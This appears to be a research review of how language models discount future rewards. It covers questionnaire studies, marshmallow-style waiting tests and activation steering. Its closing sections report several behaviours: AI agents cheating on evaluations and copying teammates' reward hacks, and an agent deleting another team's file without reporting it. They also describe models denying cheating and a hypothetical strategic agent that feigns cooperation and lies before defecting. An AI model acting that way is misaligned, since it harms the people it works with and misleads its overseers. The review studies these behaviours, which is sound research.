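Psychologists typically measure impatience by asking people to choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and language models can answer the same questions. In the earliest studies, the models looked less patient than people. Goli and Singh (2023) found this for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Ross and colleagues (2024) found steeper discounting than in humans across the models they tested. Developers have since replaced those models, and experiments on later ones have produced results ranging from great patience to no orderly discounting.

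### A hyperbolic curve for GPT-4o

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured how models' discounting varies with delay. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that amount were $2,000 after 12 months, for example, the model's weight on a 12-month delay would be 0.5. They checked whether an exponential or a hyperbolic function fit the estimated weights better.

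The hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and the exponential curve fitted them poorly. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test that the researchers used to measure capability, tended to fit the hyperbola better and the exponential curve worse. The main analysis excluded the many models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so this trend describes only models that answer consistently.

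Mazeika and colleagues consider the result important because they think it implies that larger models "place considerable weight on future value". A hyperbolic curve alone doesn't show this. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 1.6 percent, while an exponential discounter with δ = 0.99 per month gives it 55 percent. The hyperbolic discounter gives a reward more weight than the exponential discounter does only when the reward is more than 53 years away.

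Their reading is right in a narrower sense. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter and an exponential discounter both give a reward one year away a weight of 50 percent. At five years, the hyperbolic discounter gives it a weight of 17 percent and the exponential one 3 percent. A hyperbolic model is more patient about the distant future than its short-run choices would suggest, but the same pattern of discounting also makes preference reversals possible.

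A model might also produce a hyperbola without any special preference for immediate money. Suppose it adds $50 to $1,000 for each month of delay, which is simple interest at 5 percent a month. The sum required after t months is 1,000 × (1 + 0.05t), so the model's discount weights are exactly 1/(1 + 0.05t). After 60 months the sum would be $4,000. Compound interest at the same rate would give about $18,700 and an exponential curve. GPT-4o's curve may therefore reflect how it calculates fair compensation for waiting.

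### The same model measured in two ways

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that models were much more patient than people on a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between an immediate payment and a larger delayed one. Researchers estimate k from the answers by assuming that discounting is hyperbolic, so the questionnaire can't test that assumption.

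| Respondent | k per day | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin user | 0.0041 | $89 |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | $72 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 |

The models' reported discount rates were 3 to 8 times lower than those of the human controls. The factor of 3 comes from Qwen3-4B playing a heroin user. Without that role, the range was 5 to 8.

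They then tested two of the models by varying the later payment in each of the 27 questions, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model switched. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a switching point on 26 questions, with a median k of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.657. By this measure the model was less patient than the human controls, though the comparison is rough because the human figure came from the ordinary questionnaire. The switching points were so scattered that no single k describes the model well.

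Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. Qwen3-4B now had a switching point on only 10 questions, because it often chose the immediate payment however large the later one was. It preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, which implies a k of at least 2.7 per day, about a thousand times its questionnaire value. When the later payment was $85, it gave inflation as part of its reason for the same choice.

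For Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size, reasoning raised the number of switching points from 8 to 12. When it reasoned as a heroin user, it chose to wait on 22 of the original 27 questions, often explaining that patience would help its recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately.

The models' stated reasons didn't always match their choices. Playing a heroin user, Qwen3-4B preferred $47 today to $924 in 160 days. When the later payment rose to $925, the model chose to wait. Its reasoning still argued for taking the $47, so someone monitoring only the reasoning would have missed the switch.

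### Deadlines and the order of the options

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could take a deadline into account. They gave each of 30 models 960 questions about an investment that paid either $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. When a question set a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so the researchers counted choosing it as coherent.

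Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the 4-billion-parameter model, made the coherent choice only about half the time. This was mostly because it chose whichever option came first, not because it was indifferent between them. Reversing the order of the options changed its answer every time with a two-year deadline and 94 percent of the time with deadlines of one or five years.

Only frontier models scored between 95 and 100 percent: the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. Some of these may not have reasoned about the deadline. The smaller Claude models seemed to simply take the early payment whenever the deadline was under ten years, a rule that failed for longer deadlines.

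When there was no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months 94 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 88 percent of the time. The order of the options had little effect on either model. Choosing the later payment requires an annual discount rate below about 18 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94 percent of the time when that option came second and 17 percent of the time when it came first, so its overall rate of 55 percent reflects the order of the options rather than near-indifference.

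This matters for studies that average over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues do in their general method. If a model always picks the first option, averaging makes it look exactly indifferent. In their checks, GPT-4o's rankings of outcomes were stable across languages, wordings and labels, so the problem may be small for that model, but it is likely to be much greater for small models.

The deadline test measures whether a model understands that money arriving too late is useless. A model could pass it and still abandon its plans when a reward became available, and failing it may mean the model has no stable plan to abandon.

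### Models with no orderly discounting

Even a very impatient agent should want more compensation for a longer wait. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families and found that most did not follow this pattern. The models chose between smaller, sooner payments and larger ones up to 180 days away. The paper estimated how a model's chance of waiting depended on the delay and the percentage gain.

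Qwen3-4B accepted less compensation for longer delays, whereas Qwen3-8B required larger premiums for them, although it discounted only weakly over short delays. Turning its reasoning on or off changed the size of the premiums.

Tak and colleagues also tested the basic axioms of rational choice, such as transitivity, and found that models complied with them more often when they reasoned before answering. Several reasoning models still made disorderly choices about time, so general incoherence does not fully explain these failures. Because no discount function describes these models' choices, it makes little sense to call them exponential or hyperbolic.

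### Telling a model to be patient

A model's patience can also depend on its instructions. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested 12 models from six developers with lists of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to give the number of the first question where it would choose the later payment. The researchers used this number to calculate a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95.

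Researchers told each model to be oriented towards the future in some trials and towards the present in others. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, two models trained to reason before answering, changed their discount factors by close to the maximum of 0.33. GPT-4o and some others became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while GPT-4o and a small Llama model gave widely varying answers to the same question.

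This result for GPT-4o is very different from the smooth curve that Mazeika and colleagues found, possibly because the studies were designed differently. An average over many choices can be smooth even if the individual answers are noisy, whereas a model must compare several choices at once to name the row in a list where its preference switches. Asking for only one switching point also hides the inconsistency of a model that would switch back and forth.

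The choices made by DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini also changed with the situation they were told to imagine. They were more patient when imagining themselves as a finance minister and less patient as a person living through a national disaster. When told to act as an AI assistant, they favoured later payments.

Developers might use instructions like these to make an agent more patient. But an agent that responds this strongly to its instructions might also become impatient if it read that there was an emergency. It could then suddenly abandon a plan to cooperate. This would not be time inconsistency, but the people it was working with might not be able to tell the difference.

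### Why the measurements disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. But Qwen3-4B's estimated k differs sevenfold between two methods in the same study, and GPT-4o's choices look orderly in one study and erratic in another. The wording of the question, the order of the options, the use of reasoning and the treatment of inconsistent answers can all change the result, so a single discount rate for "language models" would mean little.

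Money is also a strange reward to offer a language model. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider it a poor test of discounting even in people, because people can borrow and save. The language models in these experiments are not paid and could not spend money if they were. A model may answer as a financial adviser would, or it may predict a typical person's answer, and a small change in wording could switch it from one to the other. That would explain why Qwen3-8B gave such patient answers when it played a heroin user in recovery.

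These experiments therefore provide limited evidence about how a model would behave as an agent. An agent might care about completing its task, obtaining more computing power or avoiding correction, and it might not discount those things over time the way it discounts hypothetical dollars. The monkeys are a reason for caution, because they were impatient in an abstract task but patient when foraging.

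### Locating and steering the preference

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 responsible for its choices. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell short-term from long-term preferences using each layer's activations. The best probe, at layer 26, was 99.2 percent accurate.

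A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also used activation patching to find which components affect the choice. They ran the model on two prompts with different time horizons, copied one component's activations from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. The results from patching, the probes, and two methods that estimate each component's influence with less computation together suggested that layers 17 to 35 are involved in the choice. One of the most important components was the attention part of layer 24, which carries information between positions in the text.

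The activations arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. The cases where the model would choose the short-term option separated from those where it would choose the long-term one only after the user's message, over the few tokens (the units of text a model processes) that mark the start of the model's turn. In this experiment, the model had therefore made its choice before it wrote the first word of its answer.

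The researchers then tried to change the preference by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations while it runs. This worked best at layers 19 to 22. The strongest effective setting multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise an even chance to 77 percent. Steering in the opposite direction made short-term answers more likely. Steering also shifted open-ended writing between dealing with urgent problems and planning strategically. At a slightly higher strength, the text got worse.

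The researchers call this evidence suggestive. They studied one small model, mainly on one financial task. The same layers also contained information about the reliability of a chain of reasoning, so they are not dedicated to time preference.

If the method worked in larger models, developers could use it to monitor an agent's time preference or make the agent more patient, though a more patient agent would not necessarily be consistent. Suppose steering raised δ from 0.99 to 0.995 in the cooperation model and left β at 0.6. The agent would plan to refuse gains below 200 but, when the time came, take any above 120.4. Before steering, those thresholds were 100 and 60.4. The agent would defect less often, but the range of gains that led it to break its plan would be about twice as wide. To remove the reversals, steering would have to raise β to 1. The experiment contrasted short-term with long-term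 answers, so it doesn't show which of the two parameters changed.

### Why a hyperbolic curve does not establish a reversal

To find a reversal like the one in the Monday example, researchers must ask about the same two payments when both are far off and again when the earlier one is near. Most of the experiments above don't do this. In Mazeika and colleagues' design and in the 27-question test, one payment is always immediate.

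We could fill the gap by calculation, since a hyperbolic discount function implies reversals, but only if a model uses the same weights when it compares two future payments. Suppose two models each choose a later payment over money now only if it adds at least 5 percent simple interest per month. They produce the same hyperbolic curve. We then offer both a choice between $1,000 in 12 months and $1,040 in 13 months.

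The first model discounts both payments back to today. The $1,000 is worth 1,000/1.60 = $625 and the $1,040 is worth 1,040/1.65 = $630, so it chooses the $1,040. A year later, the $1,000 is immediate and the $1,040 is worth 1,040/1.05 = $990, so it reverses its choice and takes the $1,000.

The second model's choice depends only on the time between the two payments. It requires an extra 5 percent of the sooner payment for each month between them, so it won't accept less than $1,050 for waiting one month, whenever that month falls. It chooses the $1,000 today and still chooses it a year later. Its preferences are slightly inconsistent in another way, because it treats $1,000 now as equal to $1,100 in two months when it compares them directly, but as equal to $1,102.50 when it compares one month at a time. But it never reverses its choice between two payments just because time passes.

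The choices that Tak and colleagues offered could in principle distinguish these two models. Some offered the same amounts of money two weeks apart, with the earlier payment today, in two weeks or in four weeks. However, their statistical model uses only the gap between the payments and the percentage gain. It treats $20 today or $25 in two weeks as the same choice as $20 in four weeks or $25 in six weeks, so it can't show whether the answers differed.

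### Near and distant pairs

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing for reversals. This benchmark covers 20 models and 30 biases, with 1,000 tests for each bias. Each test placed the model in the role of a manager and compared its answers to two versions of a decision. For hyperbolic discounting, one version appears to offer a near pair of rewards and the other a distant pair. The model answered each version in a separate session, so its first answer could not influence its second.

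Scores could range from −1 to 1, with positive scores indicating a bias in the human direction. The average for hyperbolic discounting was 0.24. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, had by far the highest score at 0.80, while GPT-4o scored 0.22 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.03. The lowest score, 0.00, belonged to a very small Llama model that often failed to choose any option, so that score is not good evidence of consistency.

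These scores do not support a simple link between capability and hyperbolic discounting. The two larger Llama 3.1 models scored 0.38 and 0.41, and the smallest scored 0.11, which fits the trend Mazeika and colleagues reported. But Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.15, lower than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 0.29.

A positive score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model reversed its preference. The models answered on graded scales, and the usual formula divides the difference between the two answers by the larger one. A move from 4 to 3 on a seven-point scale would score 0.25, about the average, as would a move from 8 to 6 on a longer scale. A model could therefore lean less strongly towards waiting when the reward was near, yet still prefer to wait. The average in Malberg and colleagues' results shows that many models' answers shifted towards present bias, but not how often their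 choices reversed.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models questions from well-known psychology experiments, required them to make definite choices, and classified each response as rational, human-like or neither. Their question on hyperbolic discounting comes from an example in a review of research on time preferences and probably asks about the same pair of payments at two distances in time. Each model answered 100 times.

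| Model | Rational | Human-like |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 93% |

If the question does compare near and distant payments, three of these four models nearly always gave answers that imply a reversal. But the results are so uniform that the 100 responses amount to little more than one observation per model. The example is also well known, so the models may have learned the typical human answer, or the rational one, from discussions of it. A test with unfamiliar amounts and many delays would be more convincing.

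Bini and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers across six questions about preferences, but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. They suggest that this is partly because developers train models on human feedback. If so, models might learn present bias from people even as their reasoning improves. Telling models to act as rational investors increased rational answers to the preference questions by only about 4 percent.

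Halevy's distinction between stationarity and time consistency applies to these tests too, because the models answered questions about near and distant payments without any time passing. But unlike Halevy's students, a language model has parameters that don't change between sessions, so if it receives exactly the same prompt a month later, it should give the same answers with the same probabilities. It is therefore time-invariant, at least until the developer updates it. If such a model chooses to wait when both payments are distant but takes the sooner one when it is near, we can expect it to reverse its choice if someone asks it again in a new session once the sooner payment is near.

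That inference does not extend to an agent that remembers its earlier actions. By the time a reward is within reach, the agent's prompt may contain its earlier plan, a record of its cooperation and everything that has happened since. The plan might help it keep waiting, or the long record might lead it to give up. Because this prompt differs from the one a model gets in a fresh session, researchers have to observe the agent while it waits.

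## What language models do when they must keep waiting

In the Stanford marshmallow test, psychologists left a young child alone with a treat and promised a larger reward if the child waited. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) describes an early version of this test for language models. The researchers told a model that it was Janice, a child aged between two and five, and had it complete a sentence about whether she would take one candy now or wait for two. The model was more likely to wait when the delay was 15 minutes than when it was two hours. It chose only once, but in two more recent experiments the model chose again at every step, like an agent that has cooperated for a long time and could still defect at any moment.

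### One marshmallow now or two later

In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. An agent gets a reward of 1 for eating its marshmallow, which ends the episode, or 2 for waiting 20 minutes. The wait is simulated. At each step, a message tells the agent how many minutes have passed, and the agent must answer either "I eat the marshmallow" or "I wait".

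The researchers varied the agent's persona, the role described in the prompt. The persona could be a child, an adult or a senior, and could crave sweets, like them or feel neutral about them. Some prompts left out the age, the attitude to sweets or both. Some agents saw what the others in their group of six were doing, while others were alone. Some agents had to ask themselves questions before answering, while for others this was optional. There were 64 combinations and 19,200 runs.

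A survival curve shows the share of agents still waiting after each step. In this experiment, 12.5 percent of agents took the reward at the first step, so the curve dropped to 87.5 percent. It then declined slowly to 75.9 percent by the end, so 24.1 percent of agents took the reward in total. The hazard rate at a step is the share of agents still waiting just before it that take the reward at that step. It was 12.5 percent at the first step and averaged less than 1 percent per step afterwards. Manakina and colleagues also report a median time to taking the reward of 14.8 minutes, but this cannot be the median for the agents that took it, since more than half of them did so immediately.

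The hazard rate can fall even if no individual agent becomes more patient. Suppose half of the agents have a 20 percent chance of taking the reward at every step and the other half never take it. The hazard rate is 10 percent at the first step but only 1.9 percent at the eleventh, because most of the impulsive agents have already taken the reward. Hazard rates also fall where there is no obvious temptation. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that AI agents become less likely to fail at each successive stage of a task.

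### The same test on eight models

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, the same researchers, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), extended the test to eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-3.1. They report that 6.2 percent of all agents took the reward at the first opportunity and 17.6 percent took it at some point. But they count 14,025 takers in 84,540 runs, which is 16.6 percent. The higher figure appears to be an average over the experimental conditions, with each condition weighted equally regardless of how many runs it had.

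They also report that the median taker waited about 17 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures and would suggest that takers typically held out for a long time before changing their minds. The average wait over all runs was 16.5 minutes, and the agents that waited to the end account for almost all of that, so most takers must have taken the reward much earlier.

GPT-4o mini almost never took the reward. Gemini mostly took it in the first few minutes. For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral's Devstral Small, takings peaked early and rose again in the last six minutes. Both papers report exactly 15 invalid runs, so the Gemini data probably come from the first study, and the two studies should not count as independent evidence.

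### What made agents take the reward

In both studies, the researchers estimated how much each factor multiplied the odds of taking the reward at a given step. A number above 1 means the first condition listed made taking it more likely.

| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Child, compared with adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Senior, compared with adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Likes sweets, compared with craves them | 0.28 | 0.45 |
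| Neutral about sweets, compared with craves them | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Must question itself, compared with may | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Alone, compared with seeing others | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The personas had by far the largest effects. Multiplying the odds by 66.3 would raise a 0.1 percent chance of taking the reward at some step to 6 percent. In both studies, almost every agent waited to the end when the researchers removed both the age and the attitude to sweets from the prompt, so the personas seem to have caused most of the taking. A model playing a child who craves sweets may eat the marshmallow because it expects such a child to do so.

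Seeing other agents made Gemini slightly more likely to take the reward. Of the agents that were alone, 76.3 percent waited to the end, compared with 75.4 percent of those that saw others. The effect disappeared across the eight models combined. If those data include the Gemini runs, the other seven models must have shown no effect on average, or a slight opposite one. An agent that copied its peers could still defect suddenly when one of them did, but these experiments give little reason to expect this in general.

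Forced self-questioning made agents less likely to wait, although Manakina and colleagues had expected it to help. In the first study, 74.1 percent of agents waited to the end when self-questioning was mandatory, compared with 77.6 percent when it was optional. The researchers suggest that the questions draw attention to the temptation. Children in the original experiments also gave up sooner when they concentrated on the treat.

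### The reasons that agents gave

The agents wrote out some reasoning before each answer. Bogdanov and colleagues had another language model sort each taker's final reasoning into seven categories, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 200. Of all takers, 37.4 percent cited an impulse or craving and 34.4 percent weighed pros and cons.

The models' reasons for taking the reward changed over the episode. In the first six minutes, 42.6 percent of those that took it cited an impulse. In the last six, 16.0 percent did, while 42.4 percent weighed costs and benefits and 19.7 percent mentioned tiredness or boredom. Bogdanov and colleagues think it more likely that the models reproduced the way people write about self-control than that their willpower wore out. The personas may also account for some of the shift. Child personas mostly cited impulses and senior personas mostly weighed costs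 and benefits, so if more of the child personas took the reward early, the later reasons would come mainly from other personas.

The late cost-benefit arguments for ending the wait are odd, because the case for waiting is strongest near the end. After 18 minutes, an agent can double its reward by waiting two more, and the first 18 are gone whatever it does. An agent that takes the smaller reward at that point on cost-benefit grounds has probably made a mistake.

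Bogdanov and colleagues also looked for takers that contradicted themselves by writing both that they should wait and that they would take the reward. They divided the takers into four groups by how often they used words such as "because", "if" and "although". The contradiction rate was 0.43 percent in the group that used them least and 1.89 percent in the group that used them most. The researchers describe this as a link between longer reasoning and contradiction, although they measured the density of such words, not the length of the text. The correlation was tiny, at 0.04. Someone who considers both sides of a question will naturally use "although" more often. The analysis also left out the agents that kept waiting, so it cannot show whether elaborate reasoning made agents more likely to give in.

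Only about 170 of the 13,780 classified takers contradicted themselves by writing something like "I should wait, but I'll eat it now." These contradictions are relevant to time inconsistency because we might expect a present-biased agent to write this way at the moment of a reversal.

### Why discounting predicts taking at once or never

We can use these payoffs to work out what an agent with a fixed discount function D would do. With n steps remaining, taking the reward now is worth 1, and waiting to the end is worth 2 × D(n). Taking the 1 later is always worse than taking it now, so the agent only needs to compare taking it now with waiting to the end. It waits if D(n) is at least one half.

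As time passes, the remaining delay n falls and the discount factor D(n) rises. So an agent that prefers to wait at the first step prefers it more strongly at each later step and never takes the smaller reward. Otherwise, it takes the smaller reward immediately. This holds for any discount function that falls with delay.

| Agent | Value of 2 in 20 steps | In 10 steps | In 1 step | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
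| Exponential, δ = 0.98 | 1.34 | 1.63 | 1.96 | Never takes the 1 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 1.90 | Takes it at once |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.03 | 1.25 | 1.54 | 1.94 | Never takes the 1 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.67 | Takes it at once |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.19 | Takes it at once |

The last row shows the agent from the cooperation model. At the start, it narrowly prefers the single marshmallow. If something stopped it from eating for the first two minutes, it would wait for the remaining 18. Foresight makes no difference here, because an agent that prefers to wait now is right to expect it will keep waiting.

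In the marshmallow test, therefore, the two rewards are never both in the future, because the smaller one is available from the first step. The reversal in the Monday example happened because the 16 was a day away when the agent made its plan and became available only on Tuesday. The temptation in the marshmallow test also stays the same size, whereas in the cooperation model the agent held back for a long time because large gains were rare, and defected when one arrived.

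An agent that takes the marshmallow at once may be impatient, but its choice does not show whether it discounts exponentially or hyperbolically. Different personas could have different discount functions, which might explain why some take it at once and others never do. Discounting alone cannot explain why an agent waits for several minutes and then takes it. Such agents made up about half of the takers in the first study and, by the reported averages, nearly two thirds in the second.

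### What could cause the later takings

One possible explanation is that the agents took the reward by chance. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and Bogdanov and colleagues used a setting that kept some of this randomness. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of saying the wrong thing at each step, it has an 18 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 steps, which is close to the share of agents that took the reward.

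Errors need not be equally likely at every step. An agent may make more of them when the two options seem almost equally good. Economists often model this with a rule under which the odds of choosing one option over another grow exponentially with the difference in their values. Suppose a patient agent with δ = 0.98 takes the reward with probability

1 / (1 + e^(8 × (2 × 0.98ⁿ − 1)))

when n steps remain. It then has a 6.4 percent chance of taking the reward at the first step, 0.6 percent halfway through and less than 0.1 percent at the last step. Over the whole episode, it has about a 27 percent chance. An agent with no present bias at all could thus produce an early peak followed by a long, quiet tail, much like the curve for Gemini. It could not produce the second rise in Llama's and Devstral's hazard rates, because the value of waiting only goes up.

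An agent may contribute little to a shared fund because it doesn't care about others, discounts future benefits, or fails to plan ahead. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, developed a method for separating these explanations. They had three open models play games of up to five rounds in which players gained individually by acting against the common interest. The method jointly estimates what the agent values, its discount factor, its chance of looking only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat its last action, and two kinds of random error. This predicted new choices better than assuming that the agent planned optimally.

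Two of these mechanisms might matter in the marshmallow test. If an agent occasionally looked only one step ahead, it would then see a reward of 1 for eating and nothing for waiting, so it would eat. This would look like sudden defection after long restraint, even though the agent's preferences had not changed. A tendency to repeat the last action could instead make an agent look more patient than it was, because after answering "I wait" ten times, it might do so an eleventh time out of habit.

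The method assumes exponential discounting, so it cannot detect present bias and has not settled the question of time preference. But it gives a good reason not to treat every impatient choice as evidence of a preference. Abels and colleagues also found that standard questionnaire tasks did not consistently predict how the models behaved in the games. Those tasks concerned money, fairness and the environment, not delay, but the same problem could affect the discount curves researchers have estimated from one-shot questions.

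### Patience in a job search

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve study, inferred patience from a different kind of waiting, a job search. Models were told to imagine being an unemployed worker who receives a fixed benefit and one job offer each day. Accepting an offer means earning that wage permanently, and the worker has a small chance of dying each day. The prompt gives the average wage offer and how much offers vary. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage.

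Suppose the benefit is 100 a day, and each offer is equally likely to be 150 or 250. A worker offered 150 can gain an extra 50 today by accepting, but gives up the chance of a permanent 250. If we ignore the risk of death, an exponential discounter accepts the 150 if δ is below 0.5 and turns it down if δ is above that. Researchers can therefore work out a model's discount factor by finding the lowest wage it accepts in situations with many possible offers.

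The estimated daily discount factors averaged between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the model and the wording. Even at 0.8, a reward 30 days away keeps only about 0.1 percent of its immediate value. Cook and colleagues had expected some impatience, because developers train models to satisfy users quickly and without many follow-up questions. But the estimates for a given model and wording varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 in most cases. In some models, they changed with the size of the benefit, which should not affect how patient an agent is.

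Rewording the problem also changed the results. Mistral Small 3.1's estimated discount factor was 0.46 higher when the problem was about searching for a job than when it was about selling a financial asset, while that of Microsoft's Phi 4 was 0.38 lower. Many models had recognised the job-search problem from economics, which may explain part of the difference. Descriptions of a worker's age, occupation and background had almost no effect, unlike the marshmallow personas.

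Some of the apparent impatience was error, because nearly all the models sometimes accepted wages below the benefit, which no degree of impatience can justify. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost any wage. Larger models did better, and Gemma 3, the largest that the researchers tested fully, nearly always had a clear lowest wage it would accept. The two versions of Phi 4 with extra training in reasoning did worse than the ordinary one.

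Cook and colleagues found the models' choices less consistent here than in simple one-shot games. In one such game, where the models split money with someone else, most offered close to half, whatever the sum. Steering also changed the models' patience less reliably than their generosity. It worked well on Phi 4's patience but had no effect on Gemma 3's.

The job-search task involves less waiting than its description suggests, because Cook and colleagues presented each wage offer in a separate prompt and no model had to turn down offers day after day. They also assumed exponential discounting, so a present-biased worker would appear to have a lower discount factor. Similarly, the present-biased agent in the cooperation model accepts the same gains as a less patient but consistent agent.

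### What the agents stood to gain or lose

The rewards in all these experiments were imaginary. When an agent ate the marshmallow, the researchers recorded a 1, but the agent had not been trained to value that number. The marshmallow test is also famous, so a model may have learned from its training data that waiting is the admirable choice.

The rules allowed the agent to eat the marshmallow at any time, so eating it broke no promise, harmed nobody and was not a defection. A model trained to avoid harming people might resist a harmful gain for longer than a marshmallow, or it might give in sooner if it had learned to seek that kind of gain.

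The models were also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Those in the main job-search experiments had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and the marshmallow tests used small or older models. Twenty short exchanges are a brief wait compared with the tasks of a day or more that current agents often complete. Longer waits give rare errors more chances to occur. An agent with a 1 percent chance of giving in at each step would wait through 20 steps 82 percent of the time, but through 500 steps less than 1 percent of the time.

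## How to tell present bias from a patient agent waiting for its chance

Suppose an AI agent cooperates for a year and then takes a gain of 80 at the expense of the people it works with. At least four kinds of agent could behave this way.

A present-biased agent intended to refuse the gain from defecting until the day it could have it. A consistent agent would always have taken a gain that large but had never been offered one. A strategic agent planned to defect all along and cooperated only to win trust until it had a good chance of success. A noisy agent prefers to cooperate but sometimes makes mistakes. We can try to tell these agents apart by changing their situation.

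| Agent | Gain moved further off | Gain made larger | Advance notice of the gain | Chance to commit to refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | Switches from taking to refusing | Takes some gains that it planned to refuse | Plans to refuse, then takes it | Pays to commit if sophisticated, but not if naive |
| Consistent | Keeps the same preference | Uses one threshold, in advance and on the day | Plans to take it, then does | Won't give up a gain it means to take |
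| Strategic | Keeps the same preference unless its chance of success changes | Weighs the gain against the risk of failure | Plans to take it and hides this | Avoids any commitment it can't escape |
| Noisy | Shows no systematic change | Takes it gradually more often | Plans to refuse and usually does | Pays a little if it knows it makes mistakes |

The naive present-biased agent and the strategic agent are especially easy to confuse. If someone asks in advance, both say they will refuse the gain, and both then take it. The present-biased agent meant what it said, while the strategic agent lied because it might have lost the opportunity by answering honestly.

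### Cheating rates fit several explanations

Published data on cheating by AI agents show how hard it is to separate these explanations afterwards. The safety company Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, and measured how often each cheated on ordinary tasks. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

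In one case that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent may have put too much weight on finishing immediately, or it may never have cared about the other team. It may also have expected nobody to notice, or wrongly believed that the file was no longer in use. A cheating rate doesn't show what an agent planned before it found a shortcut, or whether it would have refused the same shortcut if asked a week in advance.

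Questioning the agent afterwards may not help much. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. On its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models often did not admit to cheating when questioned, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Even an admission would be ambiguous, because an agent might regret breaking its plan or making an honest mistake, and a strategic agent could fake regret.

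Changing the conditions is more informative. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. The strictest prompt listed prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate was 8.5 percent with this prompt and 33.0 percent without any warning. A threat should not change the rate of purely random errors, so most of the cheating was probably not random, although the warnings may also have cleared up some misunderstandings about the rules. But present-biased, consistent and strategic agents would all cheat less if cheating were worth less to them, so this result doesn't distinguish among them.

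Cheating can also spread by example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, so they were not simply learning which methods worked. An agent with a long clean record might therefore start cheating because it had just read an example, even if the gain was no larger or closer than before. Any test for present bias has to hide such examples from the agent or show them equally often at every stage.

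### What behaviour alone can reveal

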